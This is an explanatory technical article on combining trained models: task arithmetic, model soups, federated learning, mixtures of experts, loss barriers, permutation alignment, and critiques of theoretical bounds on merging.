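# Model merging and federated specialist models: what is demonstrated, what remains unstable, and which safety questions they raise

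## What it means to combine separately trained models

Model merging computes one neural network from the weights of several separately trained ones. It belongs to a wider family of methods for combining trained models. Some average the models' weights, while others leave the models intact and combine only their outputs. Most current work concerns language models, although researchers tried several of the ideas on image classifiers first.

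### Weights, base models and specialists

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies and adds, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually begins with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

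Developers usually train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large body of general text and takes the most computation. For *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of public web text, which took three days on 512 high-end graphics processors. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset. In merging, the base model is the trained network from which all the models to be combined started. A specialist is a whole model trained further from that base on one domain or task, separately from the other specialists.

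Training a model to specialise can make it worse at other tasks. Shi and colleagues trained copies of their public model, each on 50 billion further tokens of a different kind of text. The mathematics specialist's score rose from 8.2 to 53.1 on a pair of mathematics benchmarks but fell from 68.7 to 62.5 on nine general multiple-choice tests. The code specialist gained about 20 points on coding problems, but its multiple-choice score dropped to 40.5. Much of the interest in combining specialists comes from the hope of keeping these gains without the losses.

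Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. As Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The change to a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, Δ*W* = *AB*, where *A* has only *r* columns and *B* only *r* rows. With *r* = 4, the value in their study, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs 8,000 trained numbers instead of a million. The two thin matrices, together called an adapter, fit in a small file, so one copy of the base model and a folder of adapters can replace hundreds of complete specialist models.

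### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the object on which much of the merging literature builds. A task vector is the specialist's weights minus the base model's weights, number by number:

τ = θ(specialist) − θ(base)

Suppose a network has only two weights, with values (1.0, 2.0) in the base model. Fine-tuning on mathematics moves them to (1.4, 1.9), and fine-tuning a second copy on code moves them to (0.9, 2.6). The mathematics task vector is (0.4, −0.1) and the code task vector is (−0.1, 0.6). Adding both vectors to the base merges the two specialists and gives (1.3, 2.5).

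In practice, people first multiply the vectors by a merge coefficient, λ, which controls how far the merged model moves from the base. With λ = 0.5 the result is (1.15, 2.25), halfway between the two specialists, so plain averaging is a special case of adding task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing candidate values on held-out examples. Choosing a good coefficient usually requires data even though the arithmetic doesn't, which is easy to overlook when people describe merging as data-free.

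In the example, training on mathematics raised the first weight and training on code lowered it, so the sum undoes a quarter of the mathematics change. When conflicts like this make the merged model lose something a specialist had learned, researchers call it interference.

A task vector can also be subtracted from a model to weaken a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that were toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little damage to its general language modelling. Task vectors can therefore add or weaken behaviours that matter for safety, as well as transfer skills.

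For a LoRA specialist, the product *AB* is already the task vector of the matrix it modifies. Averaging the *A*s and *B*s separately gives a different result from averaging the products, but Lotfi and colleagues found that both methods worked about equally well for adapters with a common starting point, and chose the one that required less compute.

### Five ways of combining models

Merging in the narrow sense combines weights once, after the specialists have finished training, with little or no further training. The result is a single model of the original size that takes no more compute to run than any one of the specialists. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) identifies this as the main advantage over an ensemble.

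Federated learning also averages weights, but repeatedly during training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for an arrangement in which phones train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which averages them. Every round starts from a common set of weights. The paper treats a single final average, with no further rounds, as one endpoint of the same family of algorithms, so merging and federated learning differ largely in how often the separately trained copies are averaged.

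A third approach keeps the trained parts separate inside a larger network. In a mixture of experts, some layers hold several parallel modules, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. Shi and colleagues' FlexOlmo joins eight modules in this way, one trained on public data and seven on separate collections. It has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. Lotfi and colleagues instead use a router to compute a weighted mixture of adapters for each input, which amounts to a merge whose coefficients change with each input.

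An ensemble leaves the models unchanged, runs each on the same input and averages their outputs, which for language models are next-token probabilities. Because it doesn't average the models' weights, it doesn't matter how far apart they are.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more existing models, its teachers. The student can learn from several specialists and then run without them. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher supplies corrections token by token. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among recent models whose developers used this form to integrate or recover capabilities.

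Researchers use these terms differently. Cai and colleagues group merging and distillation under "model fusion" and exclude ensembles, because an ensemble still needs its source models at run time. Shi and colleagues call their router-based design an instance of model merging. Below, "merging" means only computing one set of weights from several.

| Method | Memory when running | Running cost | Access to data | Can a part come out later? |
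|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | One model | One model | None for the arithmetic; often a small test set for the coefficients | Only by redoing the merge or subtracting a stored task vector |
| Federated learning | One model | One model | Data stay with owners, who take part in repeated rounds | No simple way |
| Modules behind a router | All modules | The active modules | Owners can train modules alone; some routers need mixed data | Yes, by deleting the module and its router entry |
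| Ensemble | All models | One run per model | None for a plain average | Yes, by no longer running that model |
| Distillation | One student | One student, after extra training | Inputs and teachers' outputs, but not the teachers' training data | Not without retraining |

The entries describe typical cases, and there are exceptions. An ensemble of LoRA specialists, for example, can share one copy of the base model in memory, though it still needs a separate run for each adapter.

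The last column matters when a licence expires or an owner withdraws consent. In federated learning, each contribution has already shaped the starting point of later rounds, and McMahan and colleagues saw no reason for the server to store individual updates after applying them. Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting FlexOlmo's news module. The model got worse at writing news, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Benchmark scores cannot prove that no trace of the data remains, but FlexOlmo's design offers a stronger argument, because only the news module and its router entry learn from the news data.

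Methods that produce better results generally take more compute to run. Lotfi and colleagues compared the methods, apart from federated learning, on the same ten LoRA specialists, all built on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights. They measured average loss on 256 language tasks without labelling inputs by task. A uniform weight average did worse than every form of ensembling, and tuning the merge coefficients narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A trained router did best, though slightly worse than an idealised selector that was always given the correct task. Distilling the best ensemble into one model gave a slightly lower loss than plain output averaging and required only a single model run, but it roughly doubled the compute needed for optimisation.

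I would be a mistake to read this as a general ranking.

The router was trained on examples from all 256 tasks, which people who cannot share their data would not have, and the ten specialists were trained on pooled data from similar tasks. Merged models are usually compared with joint training, in which one model learns from all the data together. Here, even the uniform merge beat a single adapter trained on every task, although one small adapter is hardly the strongest form of joint training.

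### Why people combine models

The most obvious motive is reuse. Merging requires models with a common ancestor, and many are available. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counted more than 2 million public models on the platform, the largest repository of its kind, and over 113,000 of them were derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the Qwen figure at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day through the first seven months of 2026.

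These counts, though, include derivatives of every kind, not just merges. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to continued pretraining and 4% to quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. About half of the models on the platform have fewer than 200 downloads.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family relations among 1.86 million of these models from information that uploaders supplied. Merges turn the family tree into a network because they have several parents, whereas a fine-tuned model normally has one. Only 67% of the models had a model card, in which the developer describes a model's use and risks, so someone who reuses a checkpoint may know little about how it was made.

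Task vectors can be reused without the original training data. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face and tested whether adding one of their task vectors would improve models already fine-tuned on four text classification tasks. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. This gain is modest for a search through hundreds of candidates, but it required no new training on the borrowed task.

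Another reason to combine separately trained models is that teams can work in parallel. They need not agree on a schedule or a data mixture, and they can replace one specialist without retraining the others. Shi and colleagues first assembled FlexOlmo from four modules and later added four more.

Hospitals and banks hold text that would be useful for training, but privacy law, data sovereignty rules or intellectual property rights can prevent them from sharing it. McMahan and colleagues considered the messages and passwords that people type into their phones. Access can also depend on the user. Shi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that should draw on a company's internal code only for engineers with permission to see it. They argue that federated learning has seen little use for language models because synchronising training rounds takes substantial resources and performance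 suffers, and they offer independently trained modules as an alternative. Neither approach guarantees privacy. McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple models an update can reveal exactly which words a user entered.

### The shared base model

Most merging methods assume that all the specialists were trained from the same base model. Adding task vectors number by number requires networks with the same architecture, but that alone is not enough. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging the weights of a pair worked badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network.

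Song and Zheng call shared initialisation the single most important factor for language models as well. The explanation involves loss barriers, which are rises in error that can lie between two sets of weights, and the arbitrary order of a network's internal units. Ensembles and distillation do not need shared initialisation because they work with outputs, although models that split text into different tokens still need some translation between them. FlexOlmo does need it, since every owner trains a module against the same frozen public model.

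### Kinds of evidence

Claims about combined models rest on very different kinds of evidence. A theorem can show when averaging is safe under stated assumptions, but Cai and colleagues judge that theory cannot yet predict which combinations will succeed. Controlled experiments can isolate a method's effect on particular models and tests, though an average score may hide the collapse of one skill. Developers' reports are better evidence that a technique is in use than that it caused the reported result. A safety or security test can demonstrate a failure but cannot rule out failures that nobody tested for. Tracing studies measure how well an investigator can recover a model's ancestry under the test conditions. Legal texts establish what developers are required to do but are not evidence that they comply.

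## Theory: when averaged weights should work and when they cannot

### The loss barrier

The average of two models lies halfway along the straight line between their weights, so whether averaging works depends on the loss along that line. Take two sets of weights, A and B, for the same architecture, and let L be the loss. As *a* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture (1 − *a*)A + *a*B moves from A to B. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two models' losses:

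barrier = max over *a* of { L((1 − *a*)A + *a*B) − [(1 − *a*)L(A) + *a*L(B)] }

If A has a loss of 1.0, B has a loss of 1.2, and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 3.1, the barrier is at least 2.0. Two networks with a barrier of about zero are called linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training has found.

*Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) credits this definition to Entezari and colleagues, but usage varies. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues subtract the mean of the two end values, while Song and Zheng subtract the larger one. The definitions agree when A and B are equally good, which two specialists rarely are on any one test. Suppose a mathematics specialist has a loss of 1 on mathematics, a code specialist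 has a loss of 3, and the loss rises evenly between them. The barrier is 0 by the formula above and 1 by Frankle and colleagues' version. The averaged model has a loss of 2 and so loses half of the mathematics specialist's advantage, which shows that a merge can have a zero barrier without keeping a skill.

Frankle and colleagues tested how much the randomness of training affects where a network ends up. For each of several image classifiers, they trained two copies from the same random weights but showed each copy the images in a different order and with different random distortions. They measured the error at 30 points along the line between the trained copies' weights and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. The error rose by less than one point for a small digit-recognition network, which fits McMahan and colleagues' success in averaging small digit networks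 that started from the same random weights. It rose to the level of random guessing for every larger network.

Frankle and colleagues next trained a single network partway before copying it. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, were connected if the split came at least 3% of the way through training. For ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the split had to come at least 20% of the way through. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks and trained every copy for the full length after the split. The results were indistinguishable, which showed that the state of the network at the split mattered rather than the remaining training time.

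Fine-tuning splits a network after pretraining has finished, so one would expect no barrier between fine-tuned copies. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on photographs, clip art, sketches and chest x-rays, and found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same images. Networks trained on those images from random weights did have a barrier between them, even when they started from the same weights. Because both copies in each pair learned the same task, the result is more relevant to merging two training runs than to merging specialists in different subjects.

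### Hidden units in a different order

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier between them, because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. A very small example is enough to show this. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let network A have one input, x, and two hidden units:

output = relu(x) − relu(−x)

In network A, the two units have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). The first unit produces the output for positive x and the second produces it for negative x, so the output is always x. Swapping the units, along with their weights, gives network B, which has input and output weights of (−1, 1) and still computes x. But the average of A and B has input and output weights of (0, 0), so its output is zero for every x.

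Elsewhere on the line, the output is (1 − 2*a*)²x. If the loss is the squared error and the inputs have a mean square of 1, A and B both have a loss of 0, while their midpoint has a loss of 1, the same as a network that ignores its input. This barrier exists only because A and B number their units differently.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 such orderings for a simple three-layer network with 512 units per layer and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. The paper tests a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions found by ordinary training would have no barrier between them if their units were suitably reordered.

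One way to find that order is to run both networks on the same data and pair the units that respond most alike. Fast algorithms solve this pairing problem exactly, one layer at a time. Ainsworth and colleagues also paired units by comparing their weights, which requires no data. Reordering one layer changes the inputs of the next, and they proved that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Their algorithm therefore reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing improves. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. In the two-unit example, it would swap B's units back. Their third method, which trains the permutation to lower the averaged network's loss, worked best but required far more computation.

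Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNets independently on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found no barrier between them after aligning their units. On ImageNet a barrier remained, though they suspect that wider networks would reduce it. When they aligned and averaged two models trained on separate datasets, the merged model had a lower test loss than either parent but not a higher accuracy. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering of units can connect. Connectivity therefore depends on how networks are trained, not only on their architecture.

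Aligning many networks is harder than aligning two. Git Re-Basin's method for larger groups aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may have a high loss. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, instead aligns all the networks to a shared space, so no single model has to be the reference. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), earlier experiments support only a weak form of the conjecture, that a suitable reordering exists for each pair. They do not establish that a single reordering of each network would connect the whole group at once.

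Permuting units is not always enough to align equivalent transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight-matching algorithm can process attention layers, but their experiments used simpler networks and image classifiers. An attention layer decides how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector. If we flip the sign of all the weights that produce both vectors, the product stays the same. But averaging the flipped layer with the original gives queries and keys of zero, and reordering units will not generally undo the flip. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that uses continuous symmetries to construct low-loss curves between networks, but the straight-line average of those networks can still have high loss.

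### Shrinking activations

Matched units still do not respond identically, and averaging weakens their signals. Suppose that the inputs to two matched first-layer units have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. Averaging the weights averages these inputs, so the merged unit has a variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.6, the merged unit keeps 80% of the variance. In the unaligned two-unit network, ρ was −1, which left none. The next layer receives the weakened signal and weakens it again. If each layer kept 80%, about 11% would remain after ten layers.

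Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, measured this effect in averaged networks and called it variance collapse. Units in the deeper layers gave nearly the same output whatever the input. They correct this by rescaling each unit so that its mean and standard deviation lie between those of the two parents. As *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) explains, estimating these statistics takes a few passes of training data through the networks, so the method is not entirely data-free. For a pair of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the barrier from 16% to 1.5%. Most of that barrier therefore came from wrongly scaled units, not from the two networks having learned incompatible things.

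Jordan and colleagues found that networks with LayerNorm, a component that rescales a layer's activations, already had fairly low barriers. Transformers contain LayerNorm or something similar, so a general shrinkage of activations should affect them less. But LayerNorm computes one scale for all the units in a layer, so it cannot restore a unit that averaging has weakened more than its neighbours.

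### Why specialists from one base model usually merge

Specialists with a common base model avoid most of these problems. Song and Zheng argue that pretraining gives each hidden unit a role and that fine-tuning largely preserves it, so the units of two specialists already correspond. The specialists also tend to be close together. A barrier is a hump in the loss, and the height of a hump is limited by its width and by how sharply the loss can bend. If the curvature never exceeds K in size, then

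L(midpoint) − ½[L(A) + L(B)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖A − B‖²

where ‖A − B‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance divides the bound by four.

In Neyshabur and colleagues' measurements on clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart and two networks trained from random weights were 822 apart, which makes the bound about 21 times smaller for the fine-tuned pair if K is the same. On chest x-rays the distances were much closer to each other, at 200 and 255, so the bound differs by a factor of only 1.6. Yet the two x-ray pairs differed sharply in how similar their internal features were. On a scale from 0 to 1, one early layer scored 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.01 for the pair trained from random weights. Distance is part of the explanation, but having corresponding features appears to matter too.

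The inequality is of little use for predicting whether two particular models will merge. At a distance of 178, it guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.1 only if K is below about 0.000025. Using the bound requires measuring the curvature between the models, which is harder than measuring the averaged model's loss.

A related explanation is that small changes in the weights have nearly linear effects. If θ₀ is the base model and τ a task vector, the network's output for an input x is approximately

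f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where the gradient, ∇f, records how the output responds to each weight. If this were exact, averaging two specialists' weights would average their raw output scores. The merged model would then match an ensemble at the cost of running a single model. The standard loss for language models is convex in these scores, so the merged model's loss could not exceed the average of the specialists' losses, and the barrier would be zero.

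Crisostomi also connects task vectors to gradients. If each specialist takes a single full step of gradient descent from the base model, its task vector is the negative gradient of its own loss, multiplied by the step size. Adding the task vectors to the base model then gives the same result as one step of joint training on the sum of the losses. After that step, the specialists have different weights and each computes its next gradient at its own weights, so the equivalence becomes approximate. Longer training can improve a specialist but make it less suitable for merging.

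Even linear models can suffer interference. A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is exactly linear. If one task uses only inputs with x₂ = 0 and another only inputs with x₁ = 0, each specialist can change its own weight without affecting the other task. But if the second task's inputs also have nonzero x₁, the first specialist's change will alter the answers on the second task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) uses the term weight disentanglement for the favourable case, in which each task vector changes the network's outputs only on inputs from its own task. This definition nearly restates what a successful merge requires, but researchers can measure disentanglement directly by adding one specialist's task vector and checking how much the outputs change on another specialist's inputs.

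### A limit based on hidden states

Other theoretical work tries to establish when merging must fail. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, compare specialists' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes in one of its layers. Give every specialist the same inputs, and let D be the largest root-mean-square distance between any two specialists' hidden states. Let d be the number of values in each hidden state. The distortion of a merged model is the mean squared distance between its hidden states and those of the specialist it matches worst. Cao and colleagues' theorem states that:

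- some weighted average of the specialists has a distortion of at most D² × d/(2(d + 1))
- no merged model has a distortion below D²/4

The paper's introduction describes the larger value as a lower bound for every weighted average, but the theorem and proof show that it is an upper bound for the best merge. The lower bound is D²/4.

With two specialists, the best merged hidden state is midway between them, at a distance of D/2 from each, so the squared distance is D²/4. With three specialists at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the best point is the centre, and its squared distance from each corner is D²/3, the formula's value for d = 2. A language model's hidden state has thousands of values, so the fraction in the formula is almost exactly one half. If D is 10, the theorem places the smallest possible distortion between 25 and about 50.

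Cao and colleagues express this in terms of rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information is needed to reproduce a signal within a given error. A merged model has one set of weights and no label indicating which specialist to imitate, so it cannot get below the minimum distortion. They add that doing better would take at least log₂ N bits for N specialists, enough to identify each one. This claim is too strong, because if four specialists form two tight pairs that are far apart, one bit identifying the pair removes most of the distortion, whereas their formula requires two bits.

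The ceiling rests on assumptions that do not fit the problem well. Cao and colleagues assume that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, but when a merge collapses, the average performs badly, as many did in their own experiments. They then infer that hidden states mix linearly when the weights do, which does not follow. Suppose a hidden unit computes relu(wx) and has an output weight of zero, so changing w cannot affect the loss. For x = 1, the unit's value is 0 when w = −1 and 1 when w = 1, but at the midpoint, w = 0, its value is 0 rather than the 0.5 that linear mixing would give.

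Their proof also uses the best merge coefficients for each input separately, while an ordinary merge has to use the same coefficients for all inputs. If hidden states did mix linearly, this gap could be closed by treating each specialist's hidden states across all inputs as a single point. N points span at most N − 1 dimensions, so the same geometry gives fixed coefficients with a distortion of at most D²(N − 1)/(2N), or about 0.44D² for eight specialists. This result still requires linearity, and there is little reason to expect that to hold exactly in a language model with many nonlinear layers.

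The minimum of D²/4 follows from the triangle inequality without any of these assumptions, because a point cannot be less than D/2 away from both of two points that are D apart. It therefore applies to every model with hidden states of that size, including one trained jointly on all the data. A jointly trained model could perform every task perfectly and still have a distortion of at least D²/4 relative to the specialists, so the minimum does not imply that merging will fail where joint training would succeed.

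A bound on hidden states also does not bound task accuracy. Suppose that two specialists differ by 100 in one hidden value that the rest of the network ignores. Every merge of them has a distortion of at least 2,500, but none needs to lose any accuracy. Conversely, a tiny change in a value that decides between two answers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Cao and colleagues found that specialists with more distant hidden states tended to merge worse. The distance is therefore a plausible warning sign, but the support for it comes from their experiments, not the theorem.

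### Why adding specialists may stop helping

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, address the number of specialists. They model the weights of LoRA specialists as random draws from a normal distribution with variance σ², and assume the same correlation, ρ, between every pair. An equal average of n specialists then has a variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance falls from 1 for one specialist to 0.6 for two, 0.4 for four and 0.3 for eight. It cannot fall below 0.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that performance must level off too.

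The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it describes the spread of the weights, and the derivation does not connect that spread to accuracy. Less variance may not even be better. If the specialists were uncorrelated and their weights averaged zero, merging more of them would shrink the combined update towards zero, and the merged model would approach the base model.

The paper also gives a maximum useful number of specialists, σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ, and describes Δ as the smallest worthwhile reduction in variance from each new specialist. But the proof uses a different condition, that the total variance is still at least Δ above its limit. In the example above, with Δ = 0.01, the published formula allows 80 specialists, while requiring each new specialist to reduce the variance by at least 0.01 allows only nine.

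The assumptions are also doubtful for real LoRA specialists. The weights in a LoRA update are not independent, though a histogram of them may look normal. The update is the product of two thin matrices, so it has low rank, whereas a matrix of independent normal values almost always has full rank. Equal correlations are also unlikely. Wang and colleagues themselves found that their physics, chemistry and biology specialists changed the model in nearly perpendicular directions, while the changes made by the finance and medicine specialists overlapped considerably.

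Their second argument concerns the region of weights whose loss is within a small amount, ε, of the minimum. They measure its size by its Gaussian width, roughly how far it extends in a random direction, and associate each of M specialists with one direction of curvature λ:

width ≈ √[2ε(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_M)]

Wang and colleagues conclude that each new specialist must add less than the one before, because a square root grows more and more slowly. This holds if the terms under the root are equal, but it can fail if they grow. If 1/λ is 1, 4 and 9 for three successive specialists and 2ε = 1, the widths are 1, 2.24 and 3.74, so each specialist adds more than the one before. The conclusion can therefore fail in the case Wang and colleagues describe, where later specialists mainly add directions of low curvature, which have large values of 1/λ.

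A further theorem states that performance must decline once the merged model has too many non-zero weights. Its proof shows only that the weights still to be added are redundant, which would be a reason to stop adding specialists but does not establish that adding them lowers performance.

Wang and colleagues' experiments do show the gains levelling off. They merged between two and ten LoRA specialists based on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google language model, and averaged the scores over five runs:

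| Specialists | GENOME: mathematics | GENOME: common sense | Model Swarms: mathematics | Model Swarms: emotion in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 10.1 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 70.4 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 71.1 | 15.6 | 34.8 |
| 8 | 15.5 | 70.1 | 15.3 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 69.9 | 15.0 | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics and common sense came with the third and fourth specialists. The later declines were small, often comparable to the variation between runs, and the emotion score was highest with all ten. GENOME searches by recombining and randomly altering models and keeping the ones that score best, while Model Swarms searches by moving models through weight space towards better performers. Neither computes the fixed weighted average in the theorem, so a plateau could come from the search as well as from any limit on merging.

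The plateau also depends on the base model. Wang and colleagues merged physics, chemistry and biology specialists, then added finance and then medicine. With Gemma, the score for writing titles for physics texts fell from 56.7 with three specialists to 55.2 with five. With Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 56.3 to 57.1. The conference version, published in July 2026, extends the tests from 12 benchmarks to 19. More benchmarks can show how common the plateau is, but the theory would still lack a step linking the variance of the weights to accuracy.

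## The main merging methods and the experiments that introduced them

People merge models for two reasons. Some have several training runs of the same task and want one model that is more accurate or copes better with unfamiliar inputs. Others have specialists in different tasks and want to combine their skills in one model. The arithmetic can be identical, but conflicts between task vectors matter more in the second case because each specialist has learned something the others lack. Most of the common methods date from 2021 to 2024, and researchers first tried them on models that are small or old by current standards.

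A pair of tiny task vectors is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose two specialists share a base model with four weights, and their task vectors are

A = (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 0)

B = (−0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.05)

Plain averaging adds (0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.025) to the base model. The specialists changed the first weight in opposite directions, so A's largest change shrinks to a quarter of its size. B's largest change, to the second weight, shrinks from 0.6 to 0.25 even though A barely changed that weight.

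### Averaging several runs of one task

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then keep the best run and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the runs' weights instead. A uniform soup averages all *k* runs:

θ(soup) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)/*k*

A greedy soup starts with the run that scores best on held-out data. It then tries the others in descending order of score and keeps each one only if adding it doesn't lower the averaged model's accuracy on that data. The greedy soup can't do worse than the best single run on the held-out data, though it could on new data.

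Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, 72 times on ImageNet. They also tested the resulting models on five image sets that differ from ImageNet, including sketches and deliberately difficult photographs.

| | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on five other image sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
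| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup kept only five runs. It gained less than one point on ImageNet but almost three on the other sets, so it mainly improved robustness. With a bigger image model, ViT-G, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 runs reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the run that did best on held-out data. Gains on text were smaller, and BERT, an early Google language model, improved on only two of four classification tasks. Unlike ensembles, soups did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

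Soups rest on the assumption that all the runs lie in one low-loss region, so no barrier separates them. Runs with high learning rates often broke this assumption, and the greedy procedure usually left them out because they were also less accurate. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for how a soup of two models compares with an ensemble of the same two. Apart from a calibration factor, with *a* as the position on the line between the models,

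L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½*a*(1 − *a*)(V − C)

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line. V measures how much the two models' output scores differ across the answers to which the soup assigns substantial probability. Upward curvature favours the soup, while V always favours the ensemble but is small when the soup makes confident predictions. The approximation tracked the measured differences well once the highest learning rate was excluded.

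The size of the merged change can strongly affect results when merging models that other people have trained. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) merged ten public BERT checkpoints for each of three text tasks. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, plain averaging scored 59.9, task arithmetic 71.8 and an output ensemble 70.8. With ten models, plain averaging is task arithmetic with a merge coefficient of 0.1, so the coefficient accounts for the whole 12-point difference between the two methods. Averaging had probably left the model too close to the base.

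### Adding and subtracting skills

For specialists in different tasks, the simplest method adds all the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one coefficient:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

In the four-weight example, A + B is (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.05), and a coefficient of 0.4 gives (0.16, 0.2, 0.2, 0.02).

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including reading digits, recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures. On average, merges of two specialists kept 98.9% of each specialist's accuracy on its own task, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They reported that the average rose as they merged more specialists, whereas Yadav and colleagues later reported that it fell. The two results are compatible because Ilharco and colleagues averaged over all eight tasks, including those whose specialists were not yet in the merge, while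 Yadav and colleagues counted only the tasks they had merged.

Subtraction, or negation, uses the same formula with a minus sign, θ₀ − λτ. Subtracting A in full changes the base model by (−0.8, 0.1, −0.3, 0). On the largest of three CLIP models, negation cut average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer left target accuracy at 60.9%, so the direction of the task vector accounted for most of the effect. Training the model to do badly on the target tasks lowered their accuracy further, to 3.9%, but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

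The toxicity experiment with GPT-2 had similar controls. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of outputs toxic, compared with 0.8% for negation. An automatic classifier judged a thousand outputs from each model, so these percentages are about 18 and 8 texts. A negation result means little unless side effects are also measured, because a large enough coefficient will ruin any skill. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore requires the edited model to keep at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

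Ilharco and colleagues also combined vectors by analogy. To classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews without sentiment labels for them, they used

τ(Amazon sentiment) ≈ τ(Yelp sentiment) + τ(Amazon text) − τ(Yelp text)

where the last two vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews. With T5-base, a small Google language model, this raised accuracy from 90.8% for a model fine-tuned only on Yelp sentiment to 92.7%. Training on Amazon labels gave 93.2%.

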